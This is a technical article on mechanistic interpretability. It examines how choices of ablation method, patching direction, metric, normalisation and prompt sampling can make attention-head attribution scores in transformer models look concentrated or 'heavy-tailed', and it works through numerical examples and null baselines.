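# Heavy-Tailed Attention-Head Attribution Scores as Artifacts of the Scoring Method

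## How attention heads are scored, and when the scores count as heavy-tailed

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer what such networks compute, often want to know which heads produce a given behaviour. They score every head by its effect on the behaviour, and commonly find that a few heads account for most of the total score. Such scores are often called "heavy-tailed".

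This concentration sometimes comes from the model itself and sometimes from the scoring. To score a head, a researcher disturbs the network, measures what changes and summarises the result over many prompts. Each step involves a choice that can make the scores look more or less concentrated.

### What a head adds, and how an intervention scores it

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every attention head adds a vector of its own to the stream, and so does every MLP block, the small feed-forward network that follows the heads in each layer:

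stream after the layer = stream before it + head 1 + head 2 + … + head H + MLP

A head's attention pattern determines which positions it reads from, and a separate pair of matrices determines what it writes. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and converts it into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyses GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

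Since the stream is a sum, it is tempting to judge a head by the size of its own term. But later layers read the stream and process it non-linearly, and they can amplify a head's contribution or cancel it. Most researchers therefore run the model again with one head's output overwritten. Write h(x) for the head's output on prompt x, m(x) for the metric (the single number read from the model's output), and m(x; a) for the same number once the value a stands in place of h(x). The head score is

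s = m(x) − m(x; a)

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, which uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Their main metric was the logit difference, which for this prompt is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The model's average logit difference is 3.56. If overwriting a head lowered that average to 2.56, the head's score would be 1.

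Removing a head's output in this way is called ablation, and there are four common replacement values. In the table, z is a prompt from a reference set, M(z) is the model's predictions on z, and L is a loss that measures how far the predictions after ablation are from the original ones.

| Method | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a = 0 |
| Mean ablation | a = average of h(z) over the reference set |
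| Resample ablation | a = h(z) for one z drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | a = the constant that minimises the average of L(M(z; a), M(z)) |

Zero is the simplest replacement value for a head's output, but the hardest to justify. Wang and colleagues point out that it is arbitrary, because later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation keeps this offset and removes only what varies across the reference set. Resample ablation inserts the head's actual output from a different prompt.

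Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can do damage. It can delete information the head carried about the prompt. It can also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive contradictory signals. Only the damage from deletion measures what the head contributed. Li and Janson use gradient descent to search for the least harmful constant, which by definition gives an average loss at least as low as any other replacement that ignores the prompt. Some spoofing may remain, since every possible constant might convey information to later layers.

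Activation patching is more selective. The researcher writes a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, in which the relevant information is different. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so copying a head's output from one run into the other tests only what the head does with the identity of the landmark. With x as the clean prompt and x′ as the corrupted one, the copy can go in either direction:

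noising: s = m(x) − m(x; h(x′))

denoising: s = m(x′; h(x)) − m(x′)

Noising tests whether the model needs the head's clean output to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether that output is enough to restore it. The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose the behaviour needs two heads at once. Noising either head breaks it, so both score high. Denoising only one head doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted, so both score zero. If either head is enough on its own, both score zero under noising and high under denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda use these cases to warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric.

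An exhaustive sweep needs at least one run of the model per head, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a linear approximation, estimates all the scores together:

s ≈ (h(x) − h(x′)) · ∇m(x)

Here ∇m(x) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the head's output on the clean prompt, or how fast the metric changes as that output changes slightly. The formula assumes that this rate is constant from h(x) to h(x′). This approximation reduces the whole sweep to two forward passes and one backward pass, as Syed, Rager and Conmy report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

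### Five choices behind a score

Two researchers can score the same 144 heads for the same behaviour but differ in the replacement value, the prompt pair, the metric, whether they run the intervention or estimate its effect, and how they average over prompts.

Which heads can score depends on the prompt pair. Heimersheim and Nanda work through corruptions of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". If the names become "John and Mary … Mary", the correct answer changes from Mary, the second name, to John, the first. Patching then picks up heads that carry the name and heads that carry its position. If the names become "Mary and John … Mary", the answer still changes to John, but John is now the second name, so patching no longer picks up heads that carry only position. A narrower corruption should therefore leave fewer heads with non-negligible scores, even though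 the model is the same.

Mean ablation has a version of the same problem, because researchers have to choose which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names. In the task's own sentences, one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved the repetition that the model uses to solve the task. They also averaged over one sentence template at a time to keep the grammar constant.

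Besides the logit difference, common metrics are the probability of the correct token, accuracy, and KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Wang and colleagues report a logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small and an average probability of 49% for the correct name. These metrics measure different things. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally scores zero on logit difference but above zero on the probability of "Mary", because both names gain on every other word.

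In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of failure in attribution patching, both of which produce false negatives, where a head has a real effect but an estimate near zero. These errors can make the scores more or less concentrated, depending on which heads the method misses. Missing minor heads raises the leading head's share of the total, while missing the leading head can make its share fall sharply.

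Averaging looks like bookkeeping, but it can erase a head. Take one that scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half. Its signed average is 0 and its average absolute score is 2. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran into this with their own score,

I = average over prompts of |h(x) · ∇L(x)|

where L is now the model's ordinary training loss. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value and the loss as the metric. They call the absolute value "crucial", since large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. The price is that random variation no longer cancels either, so a head with no consistent effect still ends up with a positive score.

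The literature has not settled on one method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six decisions in an ablation experiment besides the choice of metric. Scoring single heads settles some of these in advance, such as the size of the unit to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies in their table use the same method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also concludes that varying the metric or the corruption method can change the interpretability result.

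### Measuring concentration

Three numbers can describe how concentrated a set of scores is. All three are calculated from absolute values, because a head that works against the behaviour matters too. For example, if five heads score 10, −4, 3, 2 and 1, their absolute scores add up to 20.

The top share is the largest absolute score divided by the sum of all absolute scores. If the largest is 10 and the sum is 20, the top share is 50%. The share can also be calculated for the top three or ten heads combined.

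The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average gap between two scores divided by twice the mean score. It is 0 when all scores are equal and comes close to 1 when one head out of many has the entire total. The five heads here form ten pairs, whose gaps add up to 40. Counting each pair in both orders, and each head against itself with a gap of zero, gives an average gap of 80/25 = 3.2. The mean score is 4, so the coefficient is 3.2/8 = 0.4.

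The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the scores, divided by the sum of their squares. It gives an effective number of heads, since it equals n when n heads have the same nonzero score and the rest score zero. In the example, it is 400/(100 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 400/130, or about 3.1.

These measures can disagree. If the same five heads are part of a 144-head model in which the other 139 score exactly zero, the top share is still 50% and the participation ratio is still 3.1, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.98 because it includes the zero scores when measuring inequality. A high Gini coefficient over all of a model's heads may therefore show little more than that most heads have nothing to do with the task, which is unsurprising for a narrow task. The top share has the opposite weakness, as it ignores how the rest of the total is spread. None of the three measures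 has a natural threshold for when scores count as concentrated.

### The strict sense of a heavy tail

In statistics, "heavy-tailed" describes a probability distribution whose extreme values are far commoner than a Gaussian (a bell curve) would allow. The textbook case is the power law, in which the chance of a score larger than s falls off as

P(S > s) ≈ C · s^(−α)

for large s. The number α is the tail exponent. With α = 2, doubling s cuts the chance to a quarter, however far out one already is. Under a Gaussian, each further doubling cuts it by a much larger factor than the one before.

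Scores can be concentrated without having a tail of this kind. If five heads perform a task and the other 139 do not, the scores will be very concentrated because there are two kinds of head, even without a power law. The strict claim requires fitting the tail, and 144 heads are too few to do that reliably. The standard method, the Hill estimator, uses only the k largest scores, and its standard error is roughly α/√k even when the data follow a power law. If the tail is the top tenth of GPT-2 small's heads, k is 14, and an estimate of α = 2 has a standard error of about 0.53 and a 95% range from about 1 to 3. The variance is finite only when α is above 2, so such a fit could not determine whether the variance is finite.

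The formula is also optimistic because it treats the heads as independent draws, whereas heads in one network are trained together and take each other's output as input. Using more prompts would make each score more precise but wouldn't add any heads to the sample. Larger models have thousands of heads, which makes the sample larger, but those heads are still dependent on each other.

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review head-ablation studies and state that head importance follows a power-law distribution, but they give no fit or citation for the statement. In the same passage, they credit Michel and colleagues with showing that 70 to 90% of the heads in BERT, an early Google language model, can be removed with little loss of performance, though Michel and colleagues' own figure is 40%. Because proper fits are lacking, "heavy-tailed"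 in this literature is best read as a loose word for concentrated.

### The claim that few heads matter

The claim goes back to two papers of May 2019. Michel and colleagues took an English-to-French translation model and set its heads to zero one at a time. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, only 8 changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. When they removed heads cumulatively in order of gradient score, they could drop 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance fell noticeably, after which it fell sharply. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model and lost 0.15 BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. But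 they kept training the encoder while a penalty switched heads off, so the remaining heads could take over the work of those removed. Their result therefore shows that ten heads can be enough for a model that has adapted to having ten, not that the original model used only ten. They also scored the intact model's heads by tracing its top prediction back through the network, and in each layer a small number scored far higher than the rest.

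Circuit studies then moved from general performance to particular behaviours. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers. They studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Ablating these heads in small models greatly reduced how much better the models predicted later tokens than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small had a large direct effect on the logit difference in the indirect object task, three raising it and two lowering it. Their circuit, the set of components they hold responsible for most of the behaviour, has 26 heads, which is 18% of the model's heads, or 1.1% when counted as pairs of a head and a token position, as in the paper.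 Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by how far their output pushes towards the correct answer and still find a "heavily right-skewed" distribution in all six models they tested.

The scores that started the discussion were not very lopsided. Michel and colleagues print the change in BLEU for each of their 96 encoder heads, so all three measures can be calculated from their table. The top share is 6.9%, the Gini coefficient is about 0.46, and the participation ratio is about 48, half the number of heads in the encoder. The eight largest changes account for 30% of the total. Noise probably explains much of this evenness. Since 88 of the 96 changes were not statistically significant, much of the sum may be chance variation on a finite test set, which spreads the total over all heads and hides any concentration.

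There is also reason to expect real concentration in some models. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a mathematical model of attention in which heads can be pruned until roughly one remains for each hidden feature in the data, so a network with more heads than features would have more heads than it needed. But the 48 effective heads of 2019 and the skewed scores of 2026 come from different networks, tasks and metrics. The scoring methods also differ: the 2019 score is an ablation, while the 2026 score is a projection of the head's output that replaces nothing. Comparing the two results therefore cannot separate a difference between models from a difference between methods. Separating them requires computing the scores in different ways for the same model and behaviour, then comparing the distributions.

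## What calculation shows about replacement values, metrics and noise

If we assume that the effect of every head is known, we can calculate the score each method would assign, and any difference in concentration between the methods must come from the scoring. Such calculations show which distortions are possible, and their direction and maximum size, but only experiments can show how often they occur in trained networks.

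### The constant part and the varying part of a head's output

A head writes something to the residual stream on every prompt, and some of what it writes may be the same every time. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of the heads that emerge when language models train on reasoning problems, separate the two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

The vector μ is the head's average output over all prompts, and δ(x) is its deviation from that average on prompt x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) gives the extreme case of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing that head could wreck the model's performance, even though the head carries no information about the prompt.

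The size of the difference depends on the metric. The easiest case is a metric that is linear in the head's output:

m(x) = w(x) · h(x) + c(x)

The readout vector w(x) gives the effect of each component of the head's output on the metric, and c(x) is what the rest of the model contributes. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference comes close to this form. The readout then points from the wrong token towards the right one, so it changes from prompt to prompt. With z as a randomly chosen reference prompt, the scores are

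zero: w(x) · μ + w(x) · δ(x)

mean: w(x) · δ(x)

resample: w(x) · δ(x) − w(x) · δ(z)

Averaged over prompts, the zero-ablation score exceeds the mean-ablation score by E[w] · μ, where E[ ] is the average over prompts, so this is the average readout times the average output. The extra term in the resample score averages to zero because z is independent of x and the deviations δ(z) average to zero. Resample ablation therefore gives the same average score as mean ablation, but it needs more prompts to estimate that average.

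In the indirect object task, the average gap between zero-ablation and mean-ablation scores can be zero. If every pair of names appears equally often in both roles, the "Mary minus John" readout on one prompt cancels the "John minus Mary" readout on another, so E[w] is zero. If instead the right and wrong tokens never change, as in a set of questions whose answer is always "yes", the readout is the same on every prompt. The deviations then average out, and every head's average mean-ablation score is exactly zero. This includes a head that pushes towards "yes" regardless of the question, even though zero ablation counts its full contribution.

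Signed averages let positive and negative effects cancel, so the squared change in the metric is worth a look too. Keep the readout fixed. Let b be the constant part of what the head adds to the metric, w · μ, and let σ be the standard deviation of what it adds. The average squared changes are

zero: b² + σ²

mean: σ²

resample: σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Resampling counts the variation twice because it removes the true variation and adds false variation from another prompt. Li and Janson show that the mean is also the least harmful constant in this linear case, so optimal ablation gives σ² as well.

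These formulas are enough to make zero ablation err in either direction. Each case in the table has four heads.

| | b | σ | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, leading head | 6 | 1 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Case 1, each other head | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Case 1, top share** | | | **86%** | **25%** | **25%** |
| Case 2, leading head | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Case 2, each other head | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
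| **Case 2, top share** | | | **37.5%** | **75%** | **75%** |

In the first case, all four heads respond equally to the prompt, but zero ablation makes one look dominant because it also has a large constant output. In the second case, one head responds three times as strongly as the others, but a constant that all four share obscures the difference under zero ablation. The two methods can also disagree about which head ranks first. A head with b = 6 and σ = 1 scores 37 under zero ablation and 1 under mean ablation, while a head with b = 0 and σ = 3 scores 9 under both.

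Whether the 86% is an artifact depends on the question. The constant output matters for finding which heads the model could do without, because deleting it changes the answer. But it is irrelevant to which heads process the information in the prompt, so the 86% is misleading for that question. Claims about concentrated scores usually concern this second question, since they describe heads as carrying out a task.

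Bhargav and Gu's own experiment shows how little can be learned about the constant part, b, from a mean-ablation score. They trained a small three-layer transformer to continue number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the last plus a fixed amount. Mean-ablating the middle layer's heads raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and they concluded that these heads depend little on their input and are comparatively less useful. The result supports the first claim, which is about σ, only loosely, because the errors are rounded to one digit and the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to fivefold. The second claim also requires b to be unimportant, which mean ablation can't test because it would give the same result however large b was.

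In a pilot on competition mathematics problems, Park and colleagues mean-ablated two different sets of five heads, and each time the model's score fell from about 60 to about 50. They attribute the similar drops to the reference average, which is hard to define when prompts vary widely in length and content. They used zero ablation instead, but they interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal. Under the decomposition, the pilot drops could also be similar because the two sets differ mainly in their constant parts.

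### When resampling and mean ablation part ways

The last two columns of the table have the same top share because doubling every score leaves that share unchanged. The columns agree only because the example is linear. In GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that the average loss from optimal ablation was less than a tenth of the average loss from mean ablation, whereas the two would be equal in the linear case.

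Researchers also disagree about which replacement is right in principle. *Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations of a network by resampling its activations, objects that zero and mean ablation fix a component at a value it may never take. Its example is a model with three modules that normally uses the first two. The model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches modules off, so it learned to use the third module whenever the second is off. If the second module's average output is zero, both zero and mean ablation have the same effect as switching it off. The model then uses the third module instead, and the second appears useless. Resampling leaves the second module on but gives it the wrong output, so the model doesn't switch to the third and performance falls.

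Li and Janson argue, conversely, that resampling does damage beyond removing information. They imagine a classifier with two inputs and two labels, in which one component alone determines the label. Without that component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. If the component's output is instead taken from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the KL divergence is infinite. If one head had an infinite score, its top share would be 100%, however high the other heads scored.

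A less extreme version keeps the scores finite. If the model is 99% sure of the right label, a logit difference of about 4.6, then deleting the head's information by mean ablation gives a KL divergence of 0.64. Resampling picks the wrong input half the time, which gives a divergence of 4.50, so the average is 2.25, or 3.5 times as much. For a head that supplies only 0.5 of the 4.6, resampling gives 2.4 times the divergence of mean ablation. Switching to resampling therefore multiplies the strongest head's score by more than the weaker one's, so under KL divergence it can raise the top share.

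Zero ablation can also spread the credit for reasons unrelated to b. *Causal scrubbing* mentions that these replacements can push activations outside their normal range. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and suggests that zeroing an irrelevant component may disturb later components that do matter.

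### The same effects under five metrics

The metric can change the top share even when the intervention stays exactly the same. Take a model that chooses between two tokens. Its logit difference, or margin, determines the probability of the right token:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

Suppose the margin is 2, so that p is 0.881. Removing the first head lowers the margin by 3, to −1, and removing any one of three other heads lowers it by 1, to 1. The remaining components contribute −4, which brings the total to 2. The last column of the table gives the participation ratio, the effective number of heads.

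| Metric | Change for head 1 | Change for each other head | Top share | Effective heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 1 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Probability | 0.612 | 0.150 | 58% | 2.5 |
| Log-probability | 1.186 | 0.186 | 68% | 2.0 |
| KL divergence | 0.829 | 0.067 | 80% | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |

Nothing about the model differs between these rows. Probability and log-probability both fall slowly at first when the model is confident, and faster as it becomes unsure, so a removal of 3 costs more than three removals of 1. KL divergence exaggerates the difference further because for small changes it grows with the square of the change:

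KL ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · (change in margin)²

Squaring alone would turn effects of 3, 1, 1 and 1 into 9, 1, 1 and 1, making the largest 75% of the total. The actual share is 80% because the curve gets steeper as it falls. Accuracy changes only if the correct token no longer ranks first, which happens only when the first head is removed.

The result for probability also depends on how confident the model was. If the margin is 10 instead of 2, separate reductions of 3, 1, 1 and 1 each leave the probability above 99.9%, but the first head's share of the total drop in probability rises from 58% to 79%. A larger, more confident model could therefore look more concentrated than a smaller one whose heads have identical effects on the logits.

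Large removals, by contrast, make probability understate concentration. Suppose the margin is again 2, and removing three heads one at a time lowers it by 12, 6 and 6. The first head gets 50% of the credit by logit difference. But each smaller removal already brings the probability down from 0.881 to 0.018, so the larger one can lower it only slightly further. The drops are 0.881, 0.863 and 0.863, which gives the first head 34%, barely more than an equal share. Accuracy gives each head exactly a third. Log-probability and KL divergence are not limited in this way and give the first head 56% and 57%. Removals this large would be unusual in the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small's average logit difference is only 3.56. They are more plausible when an ablation seriously disrupts the model.

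Accuracy gives less extreme scores when the prompts vary. If the clean margins range evenly from 0 to 6, a removal that lowers the margin by 3 reverses the answer on half the prompts, and one that lowers it by 1 reverses it on a sixth. The first head's share is then 50%, the same as by logit difference. The 100% in the table comes from giving every prompt the same margin, so accuracy is most misleading on narrow, uniform prompt sets. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which patches single directions within a model's activations, reports both a logit-difference score and the fraction of predictions that flip, and argues that the logit-difference score better reflects how well a patch worked.

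In the main example, every metric ranks the heads in the same order, except that accuracy ties three of them at zero. Two metrics can therefore pick out the same heads and still disagree about how concentrated the scores are. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares KL divergence with a measure of similarity to an internal vector, using Llama-3.1-8B on one task about capitals, and finds the same heads highlighted in nearly identical heatmaps. This is good evidence that the choice between these two metrics didn't affect which heads stood out, but the leading head could still have had 20% of the total under one metric and 40% under the other.

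Measuring effects by probability can also hide heads that work against the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* examines head 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit difference in the indirect object task. The corrupted prompt leaves the right name with an average probability of 0.03, so patching in a clean head can lower that average by at most 0.03. The researchers count a head as detected if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. With a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, a harmful head has to score below −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected.

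These thresholds are uneven when converted to log-odds, which have no floor. To score −0.027, a harmful head must lower the probability from 0.03 to 0.003, a fall of 2.3 in log-odds. A helpful head reaches the upper threshold of 0.033 by raising the probability from 0.03 to 0.063, a rise of 0.8. The harmful head needs about three times the effect in log-odds. If harmful heads drop out of the scores for this reason, the helpful heads' share of the total rises.

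KL divergence has a milder version of the problem. In the two-token model with a margin of 2, removing a head that lowered the margin by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.041, and removing one that raised it by 1 gives 0.067. Both scores are positive, so KL divergence also doesn't show which head helped and which harmed.

### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Raw logit differences are hard to compare between tasks, so researchers often convert them to fractions. For denoising, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* uses

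(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. Zero means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Call the numerator e, the head's effect, and the denominator d, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. There are two ways to combine N prompts:

average of ratios = (1/N) · Σ (eᵢ / dᵢ)

ratio of averages = Σ eᵢ / Σ dᵢ

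*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports the average fractional decrease in the logit difference, which is an average of ratios. *A Implies B* (2024), which studies how language models solve propositional logic problems, first averages the logit differences used for scaling across its prompts (normally 60), as in a ratio of averages.

The choice can determine which head ranks first. For example, suppose the gap d is 4 on nine of ten prompts and 0.05 on the tenth, where the corruption hardly changes anything. Head A has an effect of 2 on each of the nine prompts and none on the tenth. Head B has an effect of 0.2 on each of the nine and 0.5 on the tenth.

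| | Head A | Head B | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ratios | (9 × 0.5 + 0) / 10 = 0.45 | (9 × 0.05 + 10) / 10 = 1.05 | B, 70% |
| Ratio of averages | 18 / 36.05 = 0.50 | 2.3 / 36.05 = 0.06 | A, 89% |

Head B leads because of a single prompt, on which dividing a modest effect of 0.5 by a gap of 0.05 gave a ratio of 10. If the gap on that prompt were 0.01, head B's average would rise to about 5 and its share to 92%. If the gap were −0.05, head B would score about −0.96 and appear harmful.

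More prompts don't necessarily solve this. Suppose the gaps vary smoothly from prompt to prompt and some of them lie close to zero. A ratio larger than t requires a gap smaller than |e|/t, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to 1/t:

P(|e/d| > t) ≈ 2 · f(0) · |e| / t

where f(0) is the density of the gaps at zero. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1, heavy enough that the ratios have no finite average. It would arise even if every logit difference in the experiment followed a Gaussian. Here the scoring method has produced a heavy tail in the strict sense, although it is a tail over prompts and not over heads. All heads share the same gap on a given prompt, so when one prompt dominates, the head scores simply reproduce the heads' effects on that prompt. They may look more concentrated than the averages over all prompts or less, depending on the prompt.

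A ratio of averages can't distort concentration in this way, because it divides every head's average by the same number, which cancels out of the top share, the Gini coefficient and the participation ratio. If that number is close to zero, the scores will be large and unstable in size, but normalising won't change their proportions. The method does give more weight to prompts with large gaps. Another way to protect an average of ratios is to drop prompts whose gap is below some threshold, though this changes which prompts the scores describe.

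Dividing by the total over all heads is also harmless to the top share, but comparisons between models are another matter. Park and colleagues scale each model's head scores to add up to 1, then measure how a head changed in training by

(share after − share before) / (share after + share before)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. A head that goes from 10% of the total to 30% gets 0.5, and so does one that goes from 0.01% to 0.03%. A map of these values can therefore show many large changes when nearly all of the movement came from one head. Because the shares have to add up to 1, a gain by one head also lowers every other head's share, even if nothing else in the model changed.

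### What pure noise looks like

A head's score is an average over a limited set of prompts, so a different set would give a slightly different score. "Noise" here means this variation between samples of prompts, since the model itself is usually deterministic. This noise alone produces some concentration in the scores.

Suppose no head has any effect, and every score comes from the same Gaussian with mean zero. The largest tenth of the scores in absolute value are those more than c = 1.645 standard deviations from zero. With φ as the Gaussian density, their share of the absolute total is

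φ(c) / φ(0) = e^(−c²/2) = e^(−1.353) ≈ 0.26

and their share of the squared total is

0.1 + 2c · φ(c) = 0.1 + 2 × 1.645 × 0.103 ≈ 0.44

In a model where no head does anything, the top 10% of heads still hold 26% of the total score, or 44% if the scores are squared. A top share therefore means little until it is compared with a null, the value that noise alone would produce.

Michel and colleagues' 96 encoder heads make a useful test. The same Gaussian calculation gives the noise values for that number of heads.

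| | Pure noise | Translation model |
|---|---|---|
| Top share | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Share of the top eight | 22% | 30% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Participation ratio | 61 | 48 |

The model's scores are slightly more concentrated than noise on every measure. Only the top head stands out, with nearly twice the share that chance would give the largest of 96 scores. The effective number of heads, 48, can't be used to estimate how many heads the model uses, because 96 useless heads would give an effective number of 61.

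Noise can also hide strong concentration. Suppose one head out of 144 has a true effect of 1 and the rest have none, so that the true top share is 100%. If every score has a standard error of 0.05, the absolute scores of the other 143 heads add up to about 143 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 5.7, and the leading head's measured share is about 15%. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 takes 25 times as many prompts and raises the share to 47%. The same model therefore looks more concentrated when a researcher uses more prompts. Noise affects squared scores less, because squaring shrinks small errors. With a standard error of 0.05, the leading head has about 74% of the squared total.

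The dilution is much worse if the scoring method takes absolute values before averaging. Suppose every head's single-prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 1 for the leading head and 0 for the rest. Averaging first brings the top share close to 100% as prompts accumulate. Taking absolute values first gives the leading head a score of 1.17 and each of the others 0.80, however many prompts there are, so the top share stays at 1.0%, compared with 0.7% if all heads were equal. Michel and colleagues' gradient score takes absolute values first, as does the head importance score in *Thinking Sparks!*, which sums absolute scores over all inputs. This order does have the advantage of crediting heads whose effects change sign between prompts.

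KL divergence is never negative on any prompt, so it behaves like an absolute value. Li and Janson give a reason to use it anyway, which is that it uses much more information from each prompt. Most text provides only one next token per prompt, while KL divergence compares the ablated model with the intact model's whole predicted distribution. The average therefore stabilizes over fewer prompts.

The 26% null assumes that all heads are equally noisy, which is unlikely. If a tenth of the heads had five times the noise of the others, that tenth would hold 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 36% of the absolute total, and the top tenth by size would hold at least as much. A better null would use the measured effects. For each prompt, it would with probability one half reverse the sign of every head's effect, then average over prompts and recompute the top share. Repeating this many times would give the null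 distribution. The random reversals cancel consistent effects while roughly preserving each head's noise level and the correlations between heads. The method needs effects that can be positive or negative, so it doesn't work for KL divergence.

Counting the heads that stand out has similar problems. The rule of two standard deviations from the mean flags about 4.6% of Gaussian scores, so in GPT-2 small it would flag six or seven of the 144 heads even if all the scores were noise. Chance doesn't seem to have been the main source of detections in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, which averaged over 500 prompts and found only heads already known from the indirect object circuit. The same rule is too strict when a few heads have most of the effect. If one head scores 10 and nearly all the others score zero, that head raises the standard deviation so much that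 a second head must score about 1.8 to be detected. The rule would miss a head with a sixth of the top head's effect, and the behaviour would seem to depend on one head.

### Why the highest of many noisy scores is too high

Each measured score is a true effect plus an error. The errors may average zero for every head, but they don't average zero for whichever head comes out on top, because a lucky error is part of what put it there. In symbols, with Sᵢ as the measured score of head i,

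E[max Sᵢ] ≥ max E[Sᵢ]

where E[ ] now averages over possible samples of prompts. The highest score is on average at least as large as the largest true effect, and usually larger.

Selection inflates the top share most when the heads' true effects are similar. If 144 heads have the same true effect and independent Gaussian errors, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard errors too high. With a true effect of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.1, the highest score is about 0.46, and the top share is 1.6%, more than double the true 0.7%. But if one head has a true effect of 1 and the others have none, the highest score among the others will be only about 0.26, so the top score will be almost unbiased.

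Choosing the best of several scoring methods adds a second layer of selection. A researcher who tries three metrics with two replacement values and reports the most concentrated result has chosen from six distributions, each with a top head whose score is partly luck. Scoring the chosen head again on new prompts, with the method fixed beforehand, removes this bias because luck on the first set of prompts doesn't carry over to the second. The new score will usually be lower, and a modest drop isn't evidence that the head's role has changed.

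## Experiments that change only the replacement value

The most direct way to measure how much the replacement value matters in a trained network is to keep the model, prompts and metric fixed and change only the value that replaces the head's output. Li and Janson did this in GPT-2 small with six values. Other researchers have made narrower comparisons in other models, or compared replacement values for whole circuits instead of single heads. The researchers disagree about which value is right.

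### The smallest possible gap

Li and Janson begin by asking how well the model could have performed without a given component. They make this precise with three requirements. "Performing well" means staying close to the intact model's own predictions. Only the component's output may change. And the replacement value must be independent of the prompt, so that it carries no information about it. Under these rules, putting the same vector a in place of the component's output on every prompt costs

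g(a) = E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

where L is the KL divergence. Zero ablation costs g(0), and mean ablation costs g(μ). Resample ablation draws a different a for each prompt, so it costs the average of g(a) over the draws. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* at which g is smallest. Its cost therefore can't exceed g(0) or g(μ). It can't exceed the cost of resampling either, since an average is never below the smallest value that goes into it.

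That last step works only if the draws are independent of the prompt. Counterfactual ablation doesn't meet this condition, because it uses the head's output on an altered copy of the prompt, in this case the same sentence with unrelated names. The replacement still reflects the sentence's wording, so the resulting loss could in principle fall below g(a*).

Li and Janson use the inequality to separate deletion from spoofing. Replacing a component's output with the constant a* already removes all its information about the prompt. If another prompt-independent replacement does more damage, the extra damage can't come from missing information, and they attribute all of it to spoofing. The term fits resampling, which inserts information about a different prompt. It fits zero ablation less well, because the damage there may come from losing a constant offset that later layers depend on. In both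 cases, a better constant would have avoided the extra damage.

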